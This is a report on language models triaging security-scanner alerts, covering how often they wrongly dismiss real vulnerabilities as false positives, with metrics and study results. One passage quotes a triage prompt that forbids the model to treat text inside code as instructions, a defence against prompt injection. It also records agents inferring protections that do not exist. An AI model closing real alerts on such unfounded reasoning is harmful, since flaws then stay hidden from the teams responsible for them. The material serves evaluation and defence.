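# Risks of letting language models dismiss security alerts as false positives

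## Security alerts, false positives and what a dismissal does

Security scanners search software for weaknesses an attacker could use. Static application security testing (SAST) tools read source code without running it. Dependency scanners, also called software composition analysis (SCA) tools, check a program's third-party packages against lists of known vulnerabilities. Both produce alerts, many of which are false positives, meaning there is no real vulnerability. Someone has to triage the alerts, which means deciding whether each one is real and what to do about it.

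Triaging alerts by hand is slow. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, who said triage takes about 10 minutes per alert, or 20 when a second person checks the first verdict. One scan can raise hundreds of alerts. The language models that Du and colleagues tested took an average of between two seconds and just under two minutes per alert and cost 12 cents or less, which helps explain why teams want models to do part of the sorting.

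The danger is that a model will dismiss an alert about a real vulnerability. The flaw then stays in the code, the alert leaves the queue, and usually nobody notices.

### How SAST tools trace data

Many security flaws occur when data that an outsider controls reaches an operation that an attacker could misuse, such as a database command or a system call. In SAST vocabulary, the data enters at a source, and the dangerous operation is a sink. A sanitizer is a step between them that makes the data harmless. The documentation of Semgrep, a SAST tool, gives an example of two web pages that print user input as HTML. One cleans the input first, so Semgrep reports only the other.

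To find such paths, a tool first builds a graph of the program. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the manual for its CodeQL scanner, describes a graph whose nodes are the parts of a program that carry values at run time and whose edges show where a value can pass from one node to another. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking also follows anything derived from that value, so in `y = x + 1` it treats `y` as suspect if `x` is. A typical alert of this kind reports a path from a source to a sink with no recognised sanitizer on the way.

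The graph is an approximation. Library functions may come without source code, and some calls are determined only when the program runs. Two names can refer to the same piece of memory, so one write changes both. For a large program, the full graph can also take very long to compute. Where a tool cannot determine what the program will do, its designers usually prefer a needless alert to a missed bug. Du and colleagues explain that this produces many warnings about paths the program can never take.

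Xiong and Zhang (2026) give an example of a false positive in *Sifting the Noise*. A Java program stores a user's input in a lookup table under one key and a fixed, harmless string under another. It then reads back the harmless string and uses it in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both raise an alert because they detect tainted data going into the table and data coming out, but do not track the keys. A human reader can see that the user's input never reaches the command.

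Xiong and Zhang also ran four scanners over the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test programs, about half of which contain a planted vulnerability. CodeQL flagged 68% of the safe programs, and a third tool, SonarQube, flagged 95%. The fourth, Joern, flagged only 7% of the safe programs but also found only 8% of the vulnerable ones. Adding a second scanner as a check does not help much, because CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710 safe programs.

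Those programs are artificial. In the production code that Du and colleagues studied, 328 of 433 alerts (76%) were false, and they put the share above 90% when they included alerts they had left out for missing context. The alerts concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds access and division by zero, which are only sometimes security flaws.

### How dependency scanners match versions

A dependency scanner works much more simply. According to GitHub's *Vulnerable dependency detection*, the company's scanner, Dependabot, reads a project's manifest, which lists the packages the project requires, and its lock file, which records the exact versions, including packages that other packages require. It compares these with a database of security advisories and raises an alert for each match between an advisory and a manifest. A new advisory triggers another comparison, so code that nobody has changed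 for years can get a new alert.

A match shows that a vulnerable version is present, but not that the program ever uses the vulnerable part. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran two popular scanners, Grype and Trivy, on 16 open-source projects and then inspected the code by hand. They confirmed nine of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, so 92% were false positives. The main cause was code that the project never called. In one Ruby project, the scanners raised ten alerts about a large general-purpose library, nearly all concerning web attacks, but the project never loaded the affected modules.

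The sample is small and left out any project with 20 or more reports, so 92% is a poor guide to the industry average. It does show that version matching can greatly over-report vulnerabilities. The two scanners agreed almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence that they were right. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on dependency alerts, points out that even when a program calls the vulnerable function, an attack may also depend on how someone has configured and deployed the software.

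### Real, but accepted or mitigated

A false positive is an alert that the scanner raised in error. Dismissing an alert closes it without a change to the code, and people also dismiss many alerts that are correct.

GitLab, like GitHub, is a platform where teams store and scan their code. Its *Vulnerability management policy* lists five reasons for dismissing a finding: false positive, acceptable risk, mitigating control, used in tests, and not applicable. Only "false positive" means that the scanner was wrong. "Acceptable risk" means that the organisation knows about the vulnerability and accepts it. "Mitigating control" means that something else provides equivalent protection. In GitLab's *Vulnerability Page*, an older manual page, "not applicable" covers a known and unrepaired vulnerability in a part of the application that nobody will update. "Used in tests" is a borderline case, and the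 same page does not count a finding in test code as a vulnerability.

GitHub long had only three reasons for dismissing a code scanning alert, listed in actions-cool's *Get a code scanning alert*, a copy of GitHub's reference for programmers: false positive, won't fix, and used in tests. In August 2026, GitHub announced another in *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason*. It covers a vulnerability that remains in the code while an outside control, such as a web application firewall, reduces the risk. The new reason separates these cases from "won't fix", where the team leaves the flaw alone.

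The distinctions matter for a model because each reason for dismissing an alert rests on different evidence. "False positive" is a claim about the code, which a model can try to check by reading the code. "Mitigated" depends on a protection such as a firewall, which another department may later reconfigure. "Acceptable risk" is a business decision that the source code does not record. One sample policy in GitLab's *Manage vulnerability noise at scale with auto-dismiss policies* (2026) dismisses every cross-site scripting and SQL injection alert on the ground that a firewall blocks such attacks, even though any of those alerts could be real. GitLab adds that teams should use the policy only where they have verified the protection and enforce it consistently.

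People often use the term "false positive" loosely. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts now automatically dismiss false positives for npm (public beta)* (2023) applied it to certain alerts about packages that developers use only while building software. Those packages may contain the vulnerability, but GitHub considered it less important there. In *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of why Java developers had silenced warnings from two static analysis tools, false positives accounted for only a minor share. A team's past dismissals are therefore unreliable labels for training or testing a model. Anyone who counts each one as a false positive will reward the model for dismissing real vulnerabilities that someone chose to tolerate.

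### What happens to a dismissed alert

GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* explains that dismissing an alert dismisses it on all branches, the parallel versions of the code on which a team works. GitHub records the reason, removes the alert from the project's count and moves it to a list of closed alerts. The same code raises no alert at the next scan. Anyone with the right access can reopen the alert, but they have to look for it first. The instructions mention no expiry date for dismissals.

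The reason chosen for a dismissal can also change later scans. GitHub warns that the choice "may affect whether a query continues to be included in future analysis". A query is a rule that searches for one type of flaw. GitHub does not explain in the manual how this works. If the warning is right, a run of wrong "false positive" verdicts could cause a team to miss later flaws of the same type as well as the ones dismissed, because the rule that finds them might stop running.

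GitHub also lets a user dismiss alerts in bulk, such as all those under one entry of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. So one bad judgement can close dozens of alerts.

According to GitLab's *Detect false positives automatically*, a finding dismissed as a false positive stays out of future scans unless someone reintroduces it. For dependency alerts, GitHub's *Viewing and updating Dependabot alerts* describes an audit log that records who dismissed an alert, the reason and any comment. If Dependabot's automatic rules closed an alert, GitHub can reopen it without human help, for example when a package moves from development into production use.

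Dismissing an alert hides it but keeps the record. GitLab keeps dismissed findings in its reports, where a team can revisit them, which is an advantage over telling the scanner to skip a file. Suppressions, which are standing instructions to a scanner not to report something, cause more problems over time. Xiong and Zhang cite evidence that 50.8% of them no longer silence any warning because the code has changed, though they may still hide a real vulnerability later.

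### Three roles for a model

How much harm a wrong verdict does depends on what the team lets the model do with it.

A model can label an alert and leave it in the queue. A GitLab feature, for example, examines each SAST alert of critical or high severity and attaches a badge, a confidence score and a written explanation. A person then decides whether to dismiss the alert as a false positive, and must write a comment to do so.

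A model can also recommend a dismissal, which a person approves or refuses. GitHub has a similar procedure for people, in which a user requests a dismissal and a reviewer can deny it. In one of GitHub's sample requests, the user gives the reason "No bandwidth to fix this right now", and the reviewer denies it. In practice a label can act as a recommendation, since a busy developer may read a "likely false positive" badge as advice to close the alert.

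Finally, a model can dismiss alerts by itself, using tools that already exist. Under a GitLab policy, a bot closes up to 1,000 alerts per run with no person involved, although it follows written rules about file paths and vulnerability identifiers, not a language model's judgment. The GitHub reference that actions-cool reproduces includes a command that lets any program with the right access token dismiss a code alert. A team can connect a model to that command without waiting for a vendor to offer the feature.

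### Four rates

Suppose that a scanner raises 100 alerts, of which 20 are real, and that a model sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Model dismisses | Model keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| False positive | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Four rates describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of alerts that are real before any triage: 20 of 100, or 20%.
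- The miss rate is the share of real vulnerabilities that the model dismisses: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- The removal rate is the share of false positives that the model dismisses: 76 of 80, or 95%.
- The wrong-dismissal share is the share of dismissed alerts that are real: 4 of 80, or 5%.

The model's four wrong dismissals are 20% of the 20 real vulnerabilities (the miss rate) but only 5% of its 80 dismissals (the wrong-dismissal share). A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 95% of its model's dismissals are correct, even though the model discards a fifth of the real vulnerabilities.

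That gap comes from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *r* the removal rate, the wrong-dismissal share is *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*r*). Base rates vary widely between samples. Of the dependency alerts that Zhou and colleagues checked, 8% were real, compared with 24% in the Tencent data. Xiong and Zhang judged 38% to be real in a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts for Java, and 56% in a sample of 50 for C and C++. With the miss and removal rates in the table, a model's wrong-dismissal share would be just under 2% at a base rate of 8% and 21% at a base rate of 56%.

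Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. Du and colleagues tested LineVul, an older machine-learning tool, which called every alert false. It was 76% accurate because 76% of the alerts were false, but it also dismissed every real alert, a miss rate of 100%.

Research papers mostly report precision and recall. Recall is the share of "positive" cases that a method finds, and precision is the share of its "positive" verdicts that are right, but papers differ on which cases count as positive. The model in the table has a precision and recall of 80% if real vulnerabilities count as positive, and 95% if false positives do. Xiong and Zhang count real vulnerabilities as positive in one part of their paper and false positives in the others. Du and colleagues report both versions side by side, under different names.

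"False positive rate" is ambiguous too. Zhou and colleagues use it for the share of alerts that are false, whereas Xiong and Zhang use it for the share of safe programs that a scanner flags. From here on, this report gives results from all such papers as the four rates above, whatever terms the papers used.

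## How a language model reaches a verdict on a code alert

A language model that triages an alert receives text and returns text. Other software picks the code that goes into the prompt, adds the instructions, and turns the answer into a label or a dismissal. These steps strongly affect the verdict, sometimes more than the choice of model does.

### From alert to verdict

A scanner such as CodeQL writes each finding in a standard format called SARIF. The record contains the rule and its CWE, a message, the file and line, and often the full path from source to sink. The triage software builds a prompt from this record and the code around each step of the path.

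*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2025) describes one such prompt. It gives the model a fixed role, limits it to the supplied evidence, and provides 10 to 20 rules about the CWE in question, a short checklist and a strict output format. The rules cover risky patterns, safe idioms, and operations that people often mistake for sanitizers. The prompt also forbids the model to treat text inside the code as instructions.

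The model examines the evidence and returns a verdict with a confidence grade. Under the *ZeroFalse* rules, the grade is "high" when a violation is explicit, "medium" when the pattern is common but inconclusive, and "low" when key facts are absent. The model assigns this grade by following a written rule, so it is not a measured probability that the verdict is right. The software then checks the format of the answer and stores it with the prompt, so that an auditor can later see what evidence the model had.

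GitHub's security researchers split alert triage into smaller tasks because models often skip steps in a long prompt. Their *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* covers several kinds of alerts, including those about GitHub Actions, the scripts that build and test a project automatically. One task finds out which events start the script and what permissions it has. Another examines where outside text enters, and a third looks for other scripts that call this one. Each task adds notes with exact file and line references. The model checks the notes for known causes of false positives, writes a report and reviews it for gaps. The software then opens an issue for a person to read. The researchers found about 30 real vulnerabilities this way. That count excludes rejected alerts, so it doesn't measure how many of those were real flaws.

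This pipeline discards reports with missing or inconsistent information, on the grounds that gaps often come from invented facts or from a false positive. That makes sense for researchers who hunt for exploitable bugs in other people's projects and want few wasted reports. A team that defends its own code has reason to keep such reports, since a gap can also mean that the model never found the right file. The researchers also feed the reasons for past dismissals back to the model, which helps with project-specific protections, but the model can then use one wrong dismissal to justify another.

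### Working through BenchmarkTest00171

The Java program with the lookup table, which CodeQL and Semgrep both flag by mistake, is case BenchmarkTest00171 in the OWASP Benchmark. As Xiong and Zhang reproduce it, the program does four things:

1. It reads a request header, which the user controls, and decodes it into the variable `param`.
2. It creates a map and stores the fixed string `a_Value` under `keyA-40534` and `param` under `keyB-40534`.
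3. It reads the entry under `keyA-40534` into the variable `bar`.
4. It runs the system command `echo` followed by `bar`.

CodeQL reports that the "shell command line depends on a user-provided value". That is true only if changing the header can change the command. One can check this by working backwards from the command. It contains `bar`, which comes from the map entry `keyA-40534`. The program stores only the fixed string there, and no other part of the program can alter the map in between because it is a local variable. The header therefore never reaches the command, and the alert is a false positive.

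The verdict depends on a single letter. If the third step read `keyB-40534`, the alert would be real, though the program would look almost the same. A model that judged by general appearance would give both versions the same verdict, so it would either keep a false alert or dismiss a real one.

All the evidence in this case is in a dozen lines, so it fits in a single prompt. Other OWASP cases require evidence from other files. In BenchmarkTest00866, user input seems to flow into a file path, but a helper class in another file shows that the function involved always returns the constant string "bar". In BenchmarkTest01022, the code names a weak encryption mode as a fallback, but a configuration file selects a stronger one. A model given a single prompt wrongly called both alerts real, while an agent that opened the other files correctly dismissed them.

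### Why dismissing takes more evidence than confirming

One execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that dismissing an alert means making the much larger claim that no execution can trigger the error.

One example is a bug in an Android audio driver that both a manual review and an earlier filter based on a language model had overlooked. The code rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. But the value is a 64-bit number that can be negative, and a negative number passes the check. The program then copies it into a 32-bit variable, which drops the upper half. The number −(2³² − 17) becomes 17, and the loop writes past the end of the array. Someone who explained that "the check limits the loop" would point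 to the right line but still be wrong, because the conclusion depends on the value's type, which is defined elsewhere in the kernel.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which describes a method for auditing models' reasoning about vulnerabilities, notes that a model can reach the right verdict through fabricated reasoning, so a correct verdict does not show that the explanation is sound.

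### A single prompt, plain or enriched

The simplest design is one prompt and one answer. In the plain version Xiong and Zhang tested, the model gets the scanner's finding, the whole flagged file and an outline of the repository. This takes little compute, but the model cannot look up anything else.

An enriched prompt contains context chosen by static analysis. Du and colleagues describe two systems of this kind. LLM4SA collects the code around the sink, including the functions that call it and the functions it calls, and puts hundreds of lines into one prompt. LLM4PFA gives the model the narrower task of judging whether the program can follow the reported path. Static analysis extracts the conditions that path requires, and the model judges whether they can all hold together, fetching more context as it goes. If two conditions contradict each other, the program can never take that path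 and the alert is false.

*ZeroFalse* enriches the model's prompt with the annotated path from source to sink and the rules for the CWE. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared this with a plain prompt that held only the rule, the message and five lines of code on either side of each step. They tested ten models on 58 CodeQL alerts from seven open-source Java projects, of which 35 were false and 23 real. Nine of the ten models had a higher F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, with the enriched prompt. GPT-5 rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and with the enriched prompt it dismissed 32 of the 35 false alerts and none of the real ones. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b had an F1 of 0.90 and dismissed 33 false alerts, but it also dismissed five real ones, a miss rate of 22%.

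Enrichment can also make results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.37 on the same alerts because it dismissed only eight of the false ones, and three other models got worse on the OWASP cases. A team would have to test the prompt and model it plans to use together. The labels come from comparing each alert with the fix for a known vulnerability, so a real flaw that the fix didn't address would count as false, and a model would get credit for dismissing it.

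In all these designs, the prompt includes the scanner's output as evidence. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), the usual evaluations measure only the final result and do not separately test how a model treats incorrect evidence.

### Agents that explore the repository

An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, for example to open and search files, before it answers. The model, rather than a fixed rule or a static analysis, picks what to read.

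Xiong and Zhang tested three agent programs, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent. They examined 256 OWASP cases in which SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, had dismissed a false alert that the same model had kept when given a plain prompt. The agent typically took 11 steps and read two files, and in about half the cases it opened a file other than the flagged one. In 39 cases it ran a small calculation. One flagged program, for example, used the harmless value whenever (7 × 18) + 106 was greater than 200. The sum is 232, so the dangerous branch never ran.

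The extra steps cost money. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 15 cents per alert, compared with 5 cents for Aider, which answers in one round. Extra steps can also cause errors. With DeepSeek Chat, SWE-agent misjudged 145 safe programs that the same model had judged correctly from a single prompt. The agent had gone from checking the reported flaw to looking for any flaw, such as missing cookie settings or exposed error messages. Those mistakes left false alerts in the queue but did not dismiss any real vulnerabilities.

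### The ablation on 50 OSS-Fuzz alerts

To find out which abilities help an agent, Xiong and Zhang ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time. They used five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automatically testing open-source software. They chose flaws that developers had fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the fixes. CodeQL raised 804 eligible alerts, and they drew 50 of them at random. Two people labelled the 50 separately, agreed on 43 and settled the other seven by discussion, which gave 22 false alerts and 28 real ones.

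| Set-up (all with Claude Sonnet 4) | False alerts dismissed (of 22) | Real alerts dismissed (of 28) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 21 | 1 | 96% |
| Agent without access to other files | 10 | 0 | 44% |
| Agent limited to one turn | 9 | 1 | 70% |
| Agent without calculations and similar checks | 20 | 3 | 88% |
| Agent without configuration files | 21 | 0 | 98% |
| Plain prompt | 8 | 1 | 68% |
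| Plain prompt plus related code | 12 | 2 | 76% |
| Plain prompt plus the files the full agent read | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| Plain prompt with LLM4SA's instructions | 17 | 9 | 72% |

The full agent found 95.5% of the false positives and wrongly dismissed one real alert. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when it had no access to other files. For instance, one alert about a possible integer overflow depended on types declared in a separate header file. All 26 correct verdicts that the agent lost became "unknown", so it dismissed no additional real alerts. Keeping unknown alerts in the queue takes up the team's time, but software that closes every alert the model has not confirmed would hide more than half of the real alerts in this sample.

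Giving the plain model the files that the agent had read did not increase the number of false alerts it dismissed, which stayed at eight. Xiong and Zhang therefore conclude that the agent's gain came from gathering evidence and reasoning in rounds. That fits the result for the agent with only one turn, which did about as badly as the plain prompt. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from searching and how much from having more turns to reason.

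The last row of the table deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Xiong and Zhang borrowed LLM4SA's instructions and answer format but not its method of collecting context, so the model received roughly the same code as with the plain prompt, and the main difference was the wording. The model dismissed twice as many false alerts, but it also dismissed nine real ones instead of one, which raised the miss rate from 4% to 32%.

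Fifty alerts can establish very little beyond the largest differences. One wrong dismissal among 28 real alerts is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The agent did better by one alert without access to configuration files, but that is surely chance. The mix of alerts was also odd, with at least 12 of the 22 false ones coming from a single rule that reports unused variables. To refute such an alert, the agent only has to find a place where the program uses the variable, which is a search task and hardly a security judgement. The gap between 21 and eight dismissed false alerts is too large to put down to luck, but it comes from five projects, one scanner and one model from May 2025.

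### Repeated runs that must agree

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, use that variation to find doubtful verdicts. Their consistency check runs the model several times on one alert and compares the verdicts. Another method, reasoning evaluation, also runs the model several times, then shows it the reasoning from every run and has it choose a verdict. Either method can be added to any of the designs above. In their system, the model can also request a missing definition, which the software then supplies.

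The tests covered several models and three collections of C programs: Juliet, a public set of small test cases with known flaws; FormAI, a set of programs written by a language model; and SV-COMP, from the annual competition for software verification tools. Three mid-sized reasoning models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) reached at least 98% recall and 94.8% specificity on every collection. The consistency check alone was enough on Juliet and SV-COMP, while FormAI needed both methods. Recall here is the share of real bugs that the system marks for repair or for a person's attention, so passing a doubtful alert to a person does not count as an error when the bug is real. These results correspond to a miss rate of at most 2% and a removal rate of at least 94.8%. If one alert in five were real, about one in every 190 dismissals would be wrong at those two rates.

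Some of that performance could come from memorization. Juliet and its answers have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from the test cases, but o4-mini could often still work out which case it was looking at. They therefore base their claims about new code mainly on FormAI, where they scored the model's answers against their own unpublished judgements. A separate "flipped-verdict" experiment suggested that o4-mini reasons about the Juliet cases rather than just repeating memorized answers, but it could not rule out overfitting, meaning performance that would not carry over to new code.

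Xiong and Zhang ran a weaker probe on the OWASP Benchmark. They gave three models only the name of a test case and asked whether it was vulnerable, and the models did no better than chance. This rules out memory tied to the names, but a model could still recognise the code itself, which is what it receives during triage and what the Juliet probe tested.

In a few cases the model's verdict differed from the researchers' label, and the researchers concluded from its explanation that they had been wrong. Written reasoning helps catch such errors, but it also makes the scoring less independent, because the model being tested influenced any label they changed as a result.

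Running a model repeatedly catches only the mistakes that vary from run to run. If a model wrongly dismisses a real alert in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, three runs will all dismiss it only once in a thousand times. But if the model misreads the code the same way every time, all three runs will be wrong. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that this happens. They ran each of their systems three times per alert and took the majority verdict, and the versions in which GPT-5.5 made the decision still dismissed between 11 and 18 of 40 confirmed bugs. Requiring all three runs to agree before dismissing an alert might have saved some of them.

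### Programs that trigger the flaw

Running the same model again does not provide independent evidence. A program that triggers the flaw comes much closer, because the crash occurs whether or not the model's explanation was sound. Klieber and colleagues had the model write such programs, then checked whether each one was valid. The check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm, so a valid one was strong evidence of a real flaw.

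A failed trigger does not prove that an alert is false, because the model may have got the file format wrong, called the program incorrectly or never reached the flawed line. *VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for C and C++ alerts that also tries to reproduce each flaw it classifies as real. On alerts from real projects, the system correctly kept 35 real defects but could trigger only 25 of them.

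They also ran the same trigger-building procedure on LLM4SA's verdicts. LLM4SA had judged the alerts almost equally well, with 75 correct verdicts out of 87 compared with 77, but the procedure reproduced only three flaws from its output. Most of the flaws were the same, but LLM4SA lacked information about how to reach them. A team that dismissed every alert without a working trigger would have discarded nearly all the real defects LLM4SA had found. *VulnSAGE* leaves the verdict unchanged when a run fails.

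### Letting a program analyser check or decide

Finding a way to trigger the flaw can justify keeping an alert, but dismissing one requires evidence that the flaw cannot occur. Some newer systems try to get this evidence from conventional program analysis.

In *VulnSAGE*, the model must state the facts about the program that each claim relies on, such as which object a function receives. Software checks those facts against a graph of the code. A claim with a false premise does not count, and if no claim survives, the verdict is "uncertain". The system dismissed 89 of 97 false alerts. It kept 85 of 90 real ones, dismissed four and left one uncertain. When Chen and colleagues switched the checks off on two of their data sets, the number of false alerts the system took for real rose from four to 14, while wrong dismissals rose only from two to three. The checks clearly reduced needless work,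 but there were too few real alerts to show whether they also protect against wrong dismissals.

Li and colleagues go further by having a static analyser, rather than the model, decide whether an alert can be dismissed. In their system, EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that sets up the code around the alert. The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, then checks whether the error can occur in that program for any possible value. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if the analyser rules the error out, and keeps it if the analysis fails or is inconclusive.

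The model can still cause a wrong dismissal by building the wrong program. In the audio driver, it might assume that the value lies between 0 and 16. That assumption is reasonable in normal use but excludes the input an attacker would send. EVIDENT therefore makes the model allow numeric inputs to take any value in their type's range, and checks that the small program still runs the code the scanner reported.

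On 200 alerts from Android kernel drivers, EVIDENT dismissed 49% to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the 40 confirmed bugs. The systems that let GPT-5.5 decide dismissed more false alarms, which made them 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but they missed 27.5% to 45% of the bugs. A team that chose by overall accuracy would therefore pick a system that misses real bugs over one that missed none in this test.

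EVIDENT needed about ten minutes of computing and 50 cents per alert. It missed none of the 40 bugs, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%, and 39 of the 40 came from one scanner. Li and colleagues developed their checks on the same 200 alerts, although with a different model from the four they evaluated. They acknowledge that the checks catch common construction errors but cannot prove that the small program preserves every dangerous execution of the original.

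## How often models dismiss real vulnerabilities in code

In published tests, language models have dismissed anywhere from none to more than three quarters of the real vulnerabilities they were shown. The share depends partly on the model, but at least as much on the type of weakness and on how the researchers decided which alerts were real.

### Injection flaws and weak cryptography

The test with the most real vulnerabilities is the one Xiong and Zhang ran on the OWASP Benchmark. Between them, their four scanners flagged 98.3% of the benchmark's safe programs. After SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had triaged the alerts, 6.3% of the safe programs still had one, which corresponds to a removal rate of about 94%. (The "over 92%" that the abstract gives as the starting rate is really the size of the drop.)

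Xiong and Zhang then gave the same agent the 1,415 vulnerable programs. It finished 1,411 of them and dismissed 314 as false positives, a miss rate of 22.25%. Across the two runs, about one dismissal in five was wrong.

The miss rate varied greatly by type of weakness. The paper gives most of the rates below, and the counts and the last row follow from them.

| Type of weakness | Real cases | Dismissed | Miss rate |
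|---|---|---|---|
| Weak hashing (CWE-328) | 129 | 109 | 84.50% |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 127 | 98 | 77.17% |
| Trust boundary violation (CWE-501) | 83 | 64 | 77.11% |
| Missing secure cookie flag (CWE-614) | 36 | 18 | 50.00% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 126 | 3 | 2.38% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 272 | 3 | 1.10% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 246 | 1 | 0.41% |
| LDAP and XPath injection (CWE-90, CWE-643) | 42 | 0 | 0% |
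| Path traversal and weak randomness (CWE-22, CWE-330) | about 350 | 18 | about 5% |

The first four types account for 289 of the 314 wrong dismissals, though they make up about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. The miss rate for all other types was 2.4%.

An injection flaw leaves a path in the code that the agent can trace backwards, as in BenchmarkTest00171. The other four types mostly lack a path that would show whether the alert is real. A program that uses an outdated hash function runs as its author intended, and nothing in the code shows that the function is too weak. A reviewer has to know that already and decide whether it matters for the data being hashed. Similarly, a browser may send a cookie without the secure flag over an unencrypted connection, but the harm depends on what the cookie is for. Xiong and Zhang report that the agent may treat such alerts as best-practice advice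 or infer protections that do not exist.

Some of these dismissals are arguably defensible, since a weak hash in a toy program threatens nobody. The agent also struggled to dismiss false alerts about weak cryptography, however, so it was not simply lenient about that type of flaw. In every such failure that Xiong and Zhang inspected, the code also printed error details to the user, and the agent kept the alert because of that separate flaw, much as SWE-agent did with DeepSeek Chat.

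This retention test covered only the combination of model and set-up that had removed the most false positives, so the miss rates of the other 11 combinations on the OWASP cases are unknown. For example, DeepSeek Chat with a plain prompt removed the second-most false positives, but it may have done so by dismissing many alerts of all kinds, including real vulnerabilities.

*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) reports a very different result on the same benchmark. Its system sends each Semgrep finding, with the source file and the CWE, to a model specialised in code, and keeps the finding if the model gives no usable answer. This cut false positives from 560 to 64, or by 88.6%. Judging by the published F1 scores, the system dismissed about 40 of 1,273 real alerts (3.1%). Its F1 for weak cryptography was 99.61%, which allows for about one mistake among 130 vulnerable programs, whereas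 Xiong and Zhang's agent made 98.

The scanner may be part of the explanation. Ameen and colleagues write of "maintaining" near-perfect performance on weak cryptography, which suggests that Semgrep, with the rules they used, already raised few false alerts there. In Xiong and Zhang's scan, by contrast, Semgrep flagged every safe program in that category. Even so, the model in *QASecClaw* correctly classified nearly 130 weak-cryptography alerts as real, so a miss rate of 77% is not a fixed limit of language models. The prompt may have helped, because it includes an instruction to reason about the specific CWE. Memorization may have helped too, since the benchmark and its answers are public.

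A model that does well on the OWASP cases may do poorly on real software. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 on the OWASP cases but only 0.37 on the real projects that Iranmanesh and colleagues used.

### Fifty alerts from real Java projects

Xiong and Zhang also used Vul4J, a collection of 79 reproducible vulnerabilities from 51 Java repositories. CodeQL raised 3,426 alerts on the vulnerable versions, and they drew 50 at random, judging 31 false and 19 real. They tried three models with a plain prompt and with three agent programs. Each table cell gives the removal rate followed by the miss rate.

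| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 61% / 26% | 68% / 58% | 86% / 57% |
| Aider | 77% / 21% | 55% / 11% | 93% / 57% |
| OpenHands | 68% / 11% | 39% / 0% | 93% / 67% |
| SWE-agent | 64% / 26% | 52% / 11% | 89% / 47% |

GPT-5 with OpenHands dismissed 93% of the false alerts but also two thirds of the real ones. It barely distinguished between them, dismissing about 83% of all the alerts it judged. DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands dismissed none of the 19 real alerts, but it also kept 19 of the 31 false ones, so a team would still have had to review 38 of the 50 alerts. Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands looks like the best compromise, because it dismissed about two thirds of the false alerts and two of the real ones.

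F1, the usual summary score, ranks a different system first. GPT-5 with Aider had the highest F1 in this test, 83.3%, but dismissed 57% of the real alerts. F1 here treats false positives as the positive class, so dismissing real alerts lowers it only slightly.

The individual numbers are imprecise because the samples are small. With zero wrong dismissals out of 19, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%. Some runs also failed to produce a verdict. The percentages for GPT-5 with Aider are consistent with 41 judged alerts, only 14 of them real.

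The labels are another weak point, because only two of the 50 alerts matched a known fix. One of the researchers judged the other 48, consulting other experts when in doubt, and counted an alert as real if it accurately fitted its description and category. That is a looser test than showing that an attack would work, so some of the GPT-5 dismissals counted as wrong may be of alerts that fit the rule but that nobody could exploit. I would be surprised if that explained a miss rate of two thirds, but the paper gives no way to check.

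### Known vulnerabilities among presumed false alerts

Feiglin and Dar (2026) built a larger test, *SASTBENCH*. They combined 299 entries from the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), all reported after the tested models' training data ended, with 2,438 findings from the free edition of Semgrep that they presumed to be false. The collection covers 38 languages. An agent receives the repository and a list of functions and line numbers, and must return a verdict of true or false positive.

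The ranking of agents uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. The best agent scored 0.148. The removal rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model and set-up | Miss rate | Removal rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, security prompt | 41.8% | about 65% | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, security prompt | 27.8% | about 45% | 0.110 |
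| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt | 40.9% | about 56% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 43.5% | about 57% | 0.084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 30.8% | about 42% | 0.072 |
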